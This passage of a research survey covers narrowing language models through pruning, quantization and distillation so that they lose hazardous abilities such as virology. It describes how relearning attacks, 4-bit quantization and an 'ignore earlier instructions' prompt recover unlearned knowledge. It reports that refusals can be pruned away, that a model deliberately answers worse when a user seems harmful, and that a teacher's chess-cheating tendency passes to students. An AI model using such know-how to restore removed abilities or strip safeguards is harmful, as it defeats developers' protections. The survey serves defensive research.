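Michaud and colleagues prune a network for one task by scoring each of its parts on that task. A part is usually a neuron, together with the weights that lead into and out of it. Its ablation score is

*s* = |E[*L*(θ) − *L*(θ′)]|,

where *L* is the error on an example of the wanted task, θ is the network's weights, θ′ is the same weights with this part's set to zero, and E is the average over many examples. The program deletes the parts with the lowest scores until the network is small enough.

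A large model has too many parts to switch off one at a time, so Michaud and colleagues estimate the score from the gradient:

*ŝ* = |Σᵢ *G*ᵢ × (−θᵢ)|.

The sum runs over the part's weights, and *G*ᵢ is the rate at which the error rises as weight *i* increases. This estimate is called an attribution score, and a single gradient calculation gives the scores for every part.

Suppose neuron A has weights of 0.3 and 0.4, with gradients of 0.1 and −0.05. Deleting it should change the error by about −0.03 + 0.02 = −0.01, so its score is 0.01. Neuron B has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, with gradients of 0.2 and 0.1, so its score is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, and the program deletes A first.

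The estimate assumes that the error keeps changing at the same rate until the weights reach zero. The estimate worked fairly well for neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, where the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and true scores was 0.80. The correlation was only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to.

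Both scores depend only on the wanted task. A neuron that helps with both Python and virology gets a high score and stays. To separate such abilities before pruning, Michaud and colleagues sometimes train the network further on the wanted task with a group lasso penalty. Training then minimizes *L* + λ*R*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and

*R* = Σ(*g*) √(Σᵢ θᵢ²).

The inner sum runs over the weights in part *g*, and the outer sum over all the parts. Neuron A contributes 0.5 and neuron B contributes 1.0, for a total of 1.5. A single neuron with the same sum of squared weights, 1.25, would contribute only about 1.12, so the penalty favors a network that uses few neurons.

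Group lasso also acts on neurons that the wanted task doesn't use. Weight decay pulls less on a weight as the weight shrinks, but group lasso pulls on a neuron with the same force until all its weights reach zero. If the neuron doesn't affect the wanted task, nothing in the training opposes that pull. After pruning, recovery training on the wanted task repairs the damage from the deletions.

### Entangled skills in small networks

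Michaud and colleagues first tried pruning on their parity task, in which hard problems combine easier ones. They trained each network on two separate hard problems and the easier problems that make them up, then pruned it to keep one hard problem and lose the other.

Without group lasso, accuracy on the first problem fell quickly as the researchers deleted neurons, but 1,000 steps of recovery training could restore it. That is too little training to learn the problem from scratch, so the network must have kept some of the mechanism. Unfortunately, a little more training could often restore some performance on the second problem too, even after the researchers had deleted as many neurons as the first problem allowed. Some neurons had high ablation scores for both problems.

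The amount of overlap depended on the network's random initial weights. Pruning alone robustly removed the second problem in some networks but not in others, and a developer would need to run a relearning attack to tell which kind they had.

Group lasso training worked better. After 10,000 steps of it on the first problem, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the network's ability to solve that problem, and they couldn't recover its ability to solve the second at any level of pruning. This supports passive narrowing, since the training used no examples of the skill that disappeared. But the networks were tiny, the two problems shared no task bits, and the attempts at recovery were short.

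### Even digits and Python

Michaud and colleagues then used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They started with a network that had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and pruned it to recognize only the even digits. They compared this with training a small network from scratch and with distilling the large network into a small one. Each small network had to reach 97% accuracy. Pruning generally needed fewer examples to produce a network of a given size, and it could produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other methods could not do reliably. Deleting most of the neurons quickly and repairing the network afterward often worked best.

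For language models, the narrow task was predicting Python code. Deleting neurons from Llama 3.2 1B quickly raised its error. Group lasso training made the error rise more slowly but slightly worsened the model before any neurons were deleted. Deleting neurons without group lasso, followed by recovery training, seemed more efficient, so the researchers' main comparison left out the step that had made unlearning more reliable in the parity networks. For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models predicted Python better than models trained from scratch or distilled from the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

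Pruning at random worked about as well as pruning by attribution score. In one comparison, the researchers deleted half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions. The model pruned by score needed 5,365 steps of recovery training to return to the original model's error of about 1.3. After the same number of steps, the randomly pruned model's error was 1.301. The scores gave the model a better start, but they didn't identify a set of Python neurons that mattered after recovery training.

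Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment measured ability outside the narrow task. The results show that pruning can produce a small model that does well on a narrow task, but not that it erases any ability. Deleting half of a model's neurons at random probably damages its knowledge of virology as well as its skill at Python, and training on Python alone might not repair the virology. But if Python skill can recover from random deletions, virology knowledge might recover too after training on virology text.

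### What compression loses by default

A developer who compresses a model only to save money doesn't choose which abilities the model loses. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) studied these unplanned losses in image classifiers. At each level of pruning, the researchers trained 30 classifiers on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Deleting 90% of the weights during training lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But in 637 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. The losses were larger than the gains and concentrated in fewer classes.

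Pruning most affected images that were unusual or hard to label. Even unpruned classifiers correctly identified only 39.8% of a sample of these images. Eighty-five people who examined affected and unaffected images judged that 44% of the affected ones required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects or have a wrong label. Quantization had a smaller effect, with the most aggressively rounded 8-bit version significantly affecting 119 classes and lowering average accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

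In language models, pruning damages memory for facts before it damages the ability to use information in the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters without retraining them. On average, they could delete about 30% of the weights before accuracy on trivia questions fell by more than a twentieth, and about 60% before it fell that much on a task that required learning a simple rule from examples in the prompt. Models that were smaller from the start showed the same pattern.

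Pruning might remove some dangerous virology, since much of it consists of obscure facts. But ordinary pruning doesn't distinguish these from the obscure facts a coding model needs, such as the settings of a rarely used software library. Even a heavily pruned model could still answer questions about a virology paper in its prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. And a model whose trivia accuracy falls by 5% still recalls most of the facts it did before.

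### Pruning aimed at one skill

A developer can instead look for the neurons that matter most for an unwanted skill. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, give each neuron the score

*I*(forget) / (*I*(retain) + ε),

where *I* is the neuron's importance for each dataset, usually the average size of its activation, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. One with 0.6 on both scores about 1. The method deletes the highest-scoring neurons, 2% at a time, and recalculates the scores after each round because other neurons may take over the lost function.

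In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, this cut accuracy at predicting code by about 80% and accuracy on general text by about 20%. When the loss on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. The neurons are therefore partly specialized, but either result would be poor for a commercial product.

How easily a skill could be separated from others depended on the skill and the model. In an image classifier, recognizing birds was easy to separate from recognizing other things. In language models, Python was harder to separate from other programming than programming was from general text. Skills were easier to separate in models trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, than in the Pythia models, which had no dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite, because dropout should encourage a network to keep backup copies of its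 abilities. They suspect that their method erases skills instead of hiding them, but they did not test this by retraining the models.

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried the same method on four newer models. It could remove grade-school mathematics and keep Python, but when they tried the reverse, the models produced nonsense after losing as few as 0.01% of their neurons. The researchers suggest that the two skills share neurons. In a small Gemma model, for example, they found neurons that responded strongly to both programming keywords and numbers.

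The paper's most effective method, Key Space Detection, cut performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80% on most tasks. Performance on other skills and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 10%. The method records the range of activations that examples of the unwanted skill produce. When a new prompt's activations fall inside that range, a program replaces the model's answer with a message that the query is invalid. This is a filter, much like the probes that providers use to detect misuse. It deletes nothing from the model, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

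The filter works because different skills can produce distinct patterns across many neurons even when the skills share individual neurons. Li, Sun and Weng could choose a range in the last layer of Llama 3 8B that contained nearly all the mathematics prompts and none of the programming prompts. Such a pattern is enough to detect a skill, but it doesn't show which neurons to delete.

### Deleted concepts that return

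Deleting the neurons behind an ability may not remove it permanently if the network can learn to use others. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this on DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter language model they fine-tuned to find names of people, places and organizations. They deleted the half of its neurons most associated with place names. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its answers that are correct, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes of retraining raised it to 0.915.

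The concept of a place name reappeared mainly in earlier layers, in neurons that had previously responded to similar concepts and then represented a blend of the old and new ones. Deleting the original neurons again would therefore have no effect, and deleting the neurons where the concept reappeared would also damage whatever else they did.

Lo and colleagues retrained the model on the full dataset for the task, which is much more data than a typical relearning attack uses. They also didn't compare it with a model that had never learned the concept. Their result therefore can't show how much of the old knowledge survived, but it does show that a pruned model may relearn an unwanted skill if the data for recovery training contains examples of it.

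Pruning can also remove safeguards. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that refusals in Llama 2 chat models depended on about 3% of the weights, and that removing those weights left general ability mostly intact. A developer who scores neurons only on programming could delete some of these weights by accident, so the pruned model's refusals need to be retested.

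### How rounding can undo unlearning

Quantization rounds every weight, whatever the weight does, so it offers no obvious way to select an ability for removal. It can even bring back knowledge that unlearning had hidden. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe the rounding as

*Q*(*w*) = Δ × round(*w*/Δ), with Δ = *M*/2^(*N* − 1).

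Here *w* is the original weight, *M* is the largest absolute weight in its block, and *N* is the number of bits. Δ is the distance between neighboring values the quantized weight can take.

If *M* is 0.8, Δ is 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.00625 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. With 4 bits, both values round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. With 8 bits, they round to 0.31875 and 0.33125, so the change remains.

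Many unlearning methods make only small changes to a model's weights to protect its other abilities. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that with standard methods, more than 99.9% of weights fall into the same 4-bit interval before and after unlearning. Quantizing the unlearned model to 4 bits therefore produces almost the same model as quantizing the original.

Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. With methods also designed to preserve the model's other knowledge, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After 4-bit quantization, that average rose to 83%. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference. Two advanced methods of rounding to 4 bits restored about as much knowledge as simple rounding.

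In one test on the news articles, quantization restored most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. After unlearning with gradient difference, a model scored 28.9 on questions about the articles it was supposed to forget. A model that had never trained on them scored 33.1, so the unlearning appeared to have worked. After 4-bit quantization, the unlearned model scored 50.1, close to the 54.4 that the original model scored when quantized.

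Someone can therefore recover this knowledge without training data or carefully written prompts. A user could even do it by accident when quantizing the model to fit on a cheaper computer. Developers who use unlearning to remove an ability should test the quantized version as well, especially if they plan to use it.

Larger or better-placed changes can help unlearning survive quantization, but they can also damage the model. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and changed only the parts of the network most relevant to the forgotten text. Less of that text came back after quantization, but in one case the model's score on a truthfulness test also fell from 35.1 to 0.2. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Barros, 2026) freezes the original weights and concentrates the unlearning in small added matrices, so that the changes are large enough to survive rounding.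 With one unlearning method, tested on the Harry Potter books, this raised the quantized model's score on retained knowledge from 50.2 to 58.1.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a second explanation for the recovery in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that unlearning often hides knowledge in a way that even a small change to the weights can undo. Their method imitates rounding errors on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and updates only the layers most important for forgetting. On the news articles, it lowered the quantized gradient-difference model's score on knowledge it was meant to forget from 50.1 to 28.3. The score on knowledge the model was meant to keep was 32.8, far below the original model's 55.2, though unlearning had already reduced that score to 34.2 before quantization.

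Other recent unlearning methods also withstand quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting largely held at 4 and 8 bits on MUSE and WMDP, though 4-bit quantization somewhat reduced the model's usefulness. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports low memorization of both MUSE datasets at 4 bits. Fine-tuning is a harder test because it trains the model toward the lost ability, whereas quantization moves the weights in that direction only by chance.

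Rounding can't undo pruning in this way, because a deleted weight is zero and zero rounds to zero. Any knowledge left in a pruned model must be in its remaining weights.

### How localized skills are

Researchers can identify the neurons behind a particular answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the neurons in a model's MLP blocks with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler patterns, few of which are active at once. They found that the neurons gave equally sparse descriptions of the model's computations, and they used these neurons to trace how a model reaches an output.

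Deleting the neurons a model uses to answer virology questions could also damage unrelated abilities. Michaud and colleagues cite work with sparse autoencoders that found most features spread across many dimensions of the activations. A few neurons could therefore explain one answer about a virus while each also helped with hundreds of unrelated answers. This makes tracing an ability easier than removing it without damaging others, which is consistent with the nonsense Li, Sun and Weng got when they tried to remove Python and keep mathematics.

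The experiments on pruning suggest that how localized a model's skills are depends partly on training. Group lasso separated the parity problems, and models trained with dropout had more specialized neurons. Gradient routing and related pretraining methods assign a subject to chosen weights from the start. A developer who wants to prune a finished model would probably do better to separate its skills with further training first than to rely on whatever separation already exists.

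### Testing pruning as a narrowing method

Researchers could extend the Python experiment to measure what pruning removes. They would prune three copies of a model to the same size, one by attribution score, one at random and one after group lasso training. They would then give all three, and an unpruned copy, the same recovery training on Python, and test all four on abilities that played no part in the pruning, such as Korean, law and virology. If the randomly pruned copy lost as much of these abilities as the other pruned copies while coding equally well, the attribution scores would not have helped narrow the model.

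A relearning attack to test whether pruned models retain knowledge of virology would need a comparison model of the same size. Small networks often learn more slowly than large ones, so a pruned model could seem to have lost its knowledge of virology when it only had less capacity to learn. A small network trained only on Python would be a poor comparison, because it would have to learn English before it could understand a virology paper.

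Testing O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models would avoid both problems if researchers pruned them in the same way and gave them the same recovery training before the attack. If the two models took equally long to relearn biology only after group lasso training, the penalty would account for more of the effect than the deletions.

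## Does distillation leave unwanted abilities behind?

Unlearning and pruning both start from the model's old weights, which may still hold the ability the developer wants to remove. Distillation can train a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the old model, the teacher. If the teacher's outputs no longer show any knowledge of virology, a student that starts from random weights may never learn any.

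### What the student copies

At each position in a text, the teacher and the student each give every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimize the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is the measure that Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting. Each token adds *p* log(*p*/*q*) to the divergence, where *p* is now the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. Suppose that, at one point in a program, the teacher gives 70% to "return", 20% to "print" and 10% to "pass", while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The divergence is then 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069, or about 0.085. The student learns more from the same text than it would in ordinary training, which shows only the token that came next, because the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible.

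An unlearned teacher may still contain circuits for Korean, along with others that block them. If the two cancel out, training on the teacher's output doesn't push a randomly initialized student to develop either. But a student that starts as a copy of the original model already has the Korean circuits, and it can match the teacher by learning to block them.

### Same output, different weights

Lee and colleagues tested this reasoning with the best possible teacher, an oracle model that had never trained on Korean. They used it to train two students with 100 million parameters each. One was the original model, which had learned both English and Korean, and the other started from random weights. Both trained on a mixture of English and Korean text until their output probabilities almost matched the oracle's. By then, both were about as good at English and as bad at Korean as the oracle.

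The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, over 500 steps, at ten learning rates. The student that started as the original model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights took about as long as the oracle. The results were similar for 300-million-parameter models meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. That attack was strong enough to bring even the oracle to about 50%.

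Most unlearning methods are designed to make a model's output look as if it had never learned the unwanted material. This experiment shows that a method could do that completely and still leave the ability in the weights. *RULER* (2026) similarly found traces of the forgotten records in a model's internal representations after unlearning with Bad Teacher, a method that trains a copy of the original model to imitate a random network on the forget set.

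### Unlearning first, then distilling

Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with teachers made by three unlearning methods (gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU), because a developer who had an oracle could release it directly. Maximum entropy raised the original model's error on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about what it would get by spreading its probability evenly over the vocabulary. Its error on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The researchers then distilled each teacher into a student that started with random weights, using the same kind of unlabelled text that had trained the original model, a procedure they call unlearn-and-distill.

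The student relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than its teacher did with all three methods, in both the language and arithmetic experiments. Some students were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. Kodama and colleagues' finding that tiny distilled networks never regained their missing pattern is consistent with this.

The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the maximum-entropy teacher, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%, compared with 80%. Lee and colleagues suspect that a poor teacher makes distillation less effective. A teacher that slightly favors the right answers could pass on much of an ability over millions of examples.

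A teacher might also leak the right answers by avoiding them, which gradient difference can train it to do. That method pushed the error on Korean above 30, far worse than guessing uniformly. Distillation still made that model harder to retrain, possibly because the KL divergence creates hardly any pressure to lower a token's probability further once the student also gives it almost none.

Unlearn-and-distill needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. A commenter on Lee and colleagues' forum post objected that a developer could use the same few labels to train a classifier to filter the rest. O'Brien and colleagues' filter, which used less than 1% of training compute, supports this objection. Unlearn-and-distill has a clearer advantage for a company that already plans to distill a trained model into a cheaper one.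 *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* calls such distillation an excellent opportunity for a safety intervention.

### Damaging the model instead of starting over

Distilling into random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs the copy by distillation. Each weight in the damaged copy is

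θ(damaged) = (1 − α) θ(unlearned) + αβ*N*,

where *N* is a random number of the kind used to initialize a new network. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the student starts from random weights. Suppose a weight is 0.50, its random number is 0.20, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. In the experiments, too, α mattered much more than β.

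The damaged copy then learns from the unlearned model until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the retained task or has gone through the pretraining data once. More damage takes longer to repair but makes the unwanted ability harder to relearn. To measure the benefit, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between unlearning alone and filtering UNDO closed. For example, if the unlearned model solved 90% of multiplication problems after an attack, the filtered model 50% and the UNDO model 60%, UNDO would score 75% for closing 30 of the 40 points.

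Protection rose roughly in proportion to compute for Korean, but for arithmetic it became substantial only when α reached about 0.55. Roughly 30% of the compute needed to retrain on filtered data provided about half of the protection. At its strongest setting, UNDO performed as well as filtering while using 60% to 80% of that compute and labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

These percentages count training steps, so they leave out the compute needed to run the teacher. By the usual estimates, that adds about a third to the compute for each step, which would cancel much of the saving. UNDO still did better in these experiments than sharpness-aware minimization, representation noising and UNDIAL, which distills without damaging the weights first. The commenter who proposed a classifier called the UNDO results "underwhelming" but liked the idea, and guessed that adding noise only in the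 right places could give nearly perfect protection for 1% of pretraining compute. The pruning experiments suggest that those places are hard to find.

### The test on Gemma

UNDO did less well on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. Lee and colleagues used maximum entropy or RMU to unlearn WMDP's biology or cybersecurity material, then applied UNDO with α at 0.25 and β at 0. They attacked the resulting models with seven kinds of fine-tuning. UNDO made both unlearning methods more resistant to these attacks in both subjects, but the models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance and general knowledge.

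The researchers blame too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount in Gemma's original pretraining, and this wasn't enough to repair heavier damage:

| α | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| Original model | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At 0.6, the model did no better than guessing. Even when its score fell only to 49%, it showed about a fifth less knowledge, after correcting for guessing.

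In the small models, repairing the damage at α = 0.6 took about 20% of the pretraining data for arithmetic and 35% for language. The same shares of Gemma's 2 trillion tokens would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the researchers used. Their explanation is plausible, since the small models recovered, but only a much longer run could confirm it. If they are right, strong protection for a large model requires repeating a substantial part of pretraining. A company already planning to distill the model might accept that cost, but someone who only wants to narrow a downloaded model probably couldn't afford it.

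Other work on unlearning by distillation has used different tests. *DUET* (2026) distills from a teacher that is prompted to withhold its knowledge of Harry Potter. Telling the models to ignore earlier instructions raised the teacher's score on the forgotten material from 4.5 to 37.6, but the distilled model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. The distilled model no longer depends on the prompt, but this attack can't show whether its weights still hold the knowledge. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) ran a relearning attack on a model that handles both images and text. Retraining on a fifth of the forgotten visual data raised accuracy on questions about that data only from 29.3% to 30.6%. This result is encouraging, but without an oracle for comparison it doesn't establish that the knowledge was removed.

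### Distilling only the intended use

Unlearn-and-distill is a form of active narrowing, because the teacher's unlearning requires a forget set. Lee and colleagues didn't test the passive version, which would distill an ordinary teacher only on data from the intended use, such as code.

Michaud and colleagues distilled ordinary teachers on even digits and on Python, but did not measure the students' other abilities. A student distilled from Llama 3.1 8B on Python might have no virology knowledge, or it might have acquired some from its teacher's predictions about code.

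Some of this leakage would come from training data related to the unwanted ability. For example, programs that analyze virus genomes contain comments, variable names and data about viruses. A teacher that knows biology predicts these programs better, and a student that imitates its predictions learns some biology. The developer could remove such programs from the training data, but there is evidence that abilities can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them.

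### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they call subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed answers that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model, a copy of the original, on the rest. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favorite. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

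The same group found a version of the effect in small image networks, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated the experiment 100 times. The teacher and student start from identical random weights. Each network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognize handwritten digits. The student never sees a digit and learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. On average, the student then recognized 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

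*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a setup that helps explain this. Training the teacher on digits changes its hidden layers but not the weights that produce the spare outputs, so the spare outputs still reflect what the hidden layers have learned. A student with the same starting weights can match these outputs by changing its hidden layers in a similar way.

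The theory applies to any network whose student starts close enough to the teacher. If *d* is the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, the first step of imitation moves the student by approximately

η *F* *d*,

where η is the learning rate and *F*, the Fisher information, measures how strongly changes to the weights affect the output on the training text. The product *d* · (*F* *d*) can never be negative, so a sufficiently small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. Kitkana and Arora found that the pull toward digit recognition was weak but persisted through most of training. When they removed it from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

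The direction *F* *d* can still differ greatly from *d*. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), further training gradually corrects for this distortion, and transfer strengthens with more data. This matters for narrowing because distilling a large model takes far more text than these experiments used.

### From preferences to skills

A preference for owls is much simpler than knowledge of virology. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills, like preferences, can pass from a teacher model to a student through unrelated text. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. After removing any text about counting letters or spelling, they fine-tuned a copy of the original Qwen model on the answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters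 rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when they trained only the attention layers of both teacher and student. A control model trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

Qwen already had this ability in a weaker form. To test an entirely new skill, the researchers trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then distilled it into a student on unrelated text without numbers. The student accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The skill transferred only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. A student trained on the text alone learned the answer format but accounted for none of the variation. The extra information in these probabilities, which makes distillation efficient, can therefore also transfer unwanted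 skills.

These results are the closest evidence here on passive distillation. They count against it when the student starts as a copy of the teacher's base model, but are more encouraging when the student starts from a different model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, and it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training brought it to 80.9%.

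### Does the student have to share the teacher's weights?

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a teacher's bias can transfer to a student only if the two models share a starting point. On this account, the bias shifts the teacher's output in an arbitrary way, and only a student with the same internal structure can recover the bias from that shift. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between models that differed in their initial weights, pretraining data, size or architecture.

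For students trained on a teacher's numbers, the effect was usually much smaller when the student and teacher had different base models. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

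Transfer between different models was stronger when students trained on the teacher's probabilities, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of this may be ordinary leakage, because a teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even in text that never mentions one. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training objective, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one. A developer distilling a coding model might similarly leave out virology terms, but would need a list of what to leave out.

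Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reported a more reassuring result in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. They found that subliminal learning depended on the size of those matrices and disappeared when they trained every weight, as a developer distilling a new model would. However, Tang and colleagues later found the effect in a small model when they trained every weight, so developers can't rely on full training to prevent it.

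### Fresh students and damaged copies

The safest student appears to be one that starts from different random weights than its teacher did. The students in the digit experiment also started from random weights, but they picked up their teacher's skill because the teacher had started from the same ones. Tang and colleagues found that students only 2,000 steps into pretraining acquired almost nothing from fully trained teachers, but they didn't test any students that began distillation with random weights. Such a student may also become more receptive as distillation continues.

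Kitkana and Arora note that developers often start the student from the teacher's weights because this improves the result. A company that unlearned virology, pruned the model and then distilled the original into the pruned copy would not be using the procedure that worked for Lee and colleagues, so the unlearning step might give much less protection than their results suggest.

UNDO lies between the two. With β at 0, the student is a scaled-down copy of its teacher, so the difference *d* is α times the teacher's weights. Moving along *d* would scale the weights back up and restore the hidden ability together with whatever blocks it. The theory holds best when α is small, which is also when UNDO gave the least protection. But a small α would also leave more of the old ability intact without any subliminal learning, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right. At high α,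 UNDO's resistance to relearning suggests that little Korean or multiplication came back.

Distillation may pass on tendencies even when it leaves abilities behind. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at chess and trained copies of its base model on the numbers it wrote. The copies tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model. A damaged copy might likewise regain one of its teacher's bad tendencies, even if a test on the forget set showed the unwanted knowledge was gone.

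Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way to find such a trait without knowing what it is. They compare the weight changes produced by several datasets from the same teacher. The trait should push the weights in the same direction each time, while the effects of the tasks vary. Removing that direction suppressed animal preferences with almost no effect on task performance. The assumption that useful abilities vary across datasets may fail for a coding model whose datasets all teach programming.

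### Separating the explanations

A larger test of unlearn-and-distill could start with O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. Researchers would unlearn its biology, then distill it into two students, one with new random weights and the other a damaged copy with α at 0.6. Repairing the copy might take 35% of the original pretraining data (roughly 190 billion tokens). They would then attack both students and the filtered model by training them on the 305 million tokens of biology text that O'Brien and colleagues used, nearly 40 times as much text as in the Korean attack. If the students matched their teacher at coding and reasoning but relearned biology no faster than the filtered model, too little training would be a good explanation for the weak result on Gemma.

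To test passive distillation, researchers could use both the filtered and the unfiltered model as teachers, without unlearning anything. They would distill each into an identical fresh student on the same code, then compare how fast the two students learned biology. If the unfiltered model's student learned faster, some of its teacher's knowledge must have passed through the code. Repeating the experiment without biology-related programs or biology terms in the training objective would show how much of that transfer was ordinary leakage. Training another pair of students on text written by the teachers, instead of on their probabilities, would show whether a developer could prevent the remaining transfer by giving up some of distillation's efficiency.

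## How can one test what a narrowed model has lost?

A narrowed coding model that fails a set of virology questions may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them. Something in the model may be blocking that knowledge, the test format may be causing errors, or the model may be withholding the answers.

RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, largely blocks a model's access to hazardous knowledge rather than removing it. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that clearing out the "junk" RMU adds to the activations mostly restored the model's coherence on hazardous subjects and brought back a significant proportion, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge.

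A test's format can make a loss look larger or smaller than it is. Some of the coding models that Harmon and colleagues tested failed multiple-choice questions because they wrote a number instead of the letter beside it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests also understate how much methods such as NPO damage wanted abilities, and recommends adding questions that the model answers in its own words.

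Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds answers. The model answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user meant harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They traced the drop to a single internal feature, linked to refusal, that kept the model from attending to the right answer. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

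### A ladder of tests

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of tests, which closely follows the requirements that Casper, a co-author, had set out the year before. Of the 17 earlier studies the paper surveyed, none had tried other languages or jailbreaks, and only one had tried retraining the model. Researchers have since added tests of answer probabilities and individual neurons. The table starts with tests that any user could run and ends with ones that require the model's weights.

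| Test | If it finds the knowledge | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Anyone who asks can get it | The model may be hiding it |
| Reworded or translated questions | The loss covers only some wordings or languages | The model may not understand the language |
| Adversarial prompts | An attacker can get it without the weights | A better prompt may exist |
| Open-book tests | The model can use the material, or still knows what the material leaves out | The model may be bad at using documents |
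| Answer probabilities | The model still favors right answers | Scrambled activations may be hiding the preference |
| Probes on activations | The activations still separate right from wrong | The knowledge may be in the weights but not reach the activations |
| Restoring neurons | The rest of the network still holds it | The block may involve many more neurons |
| Relearning, compared with a filtered-from-scratch model | If relearning is faster, something useful survived | A stronger attack may succeed |

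### Questions, prompts and open books

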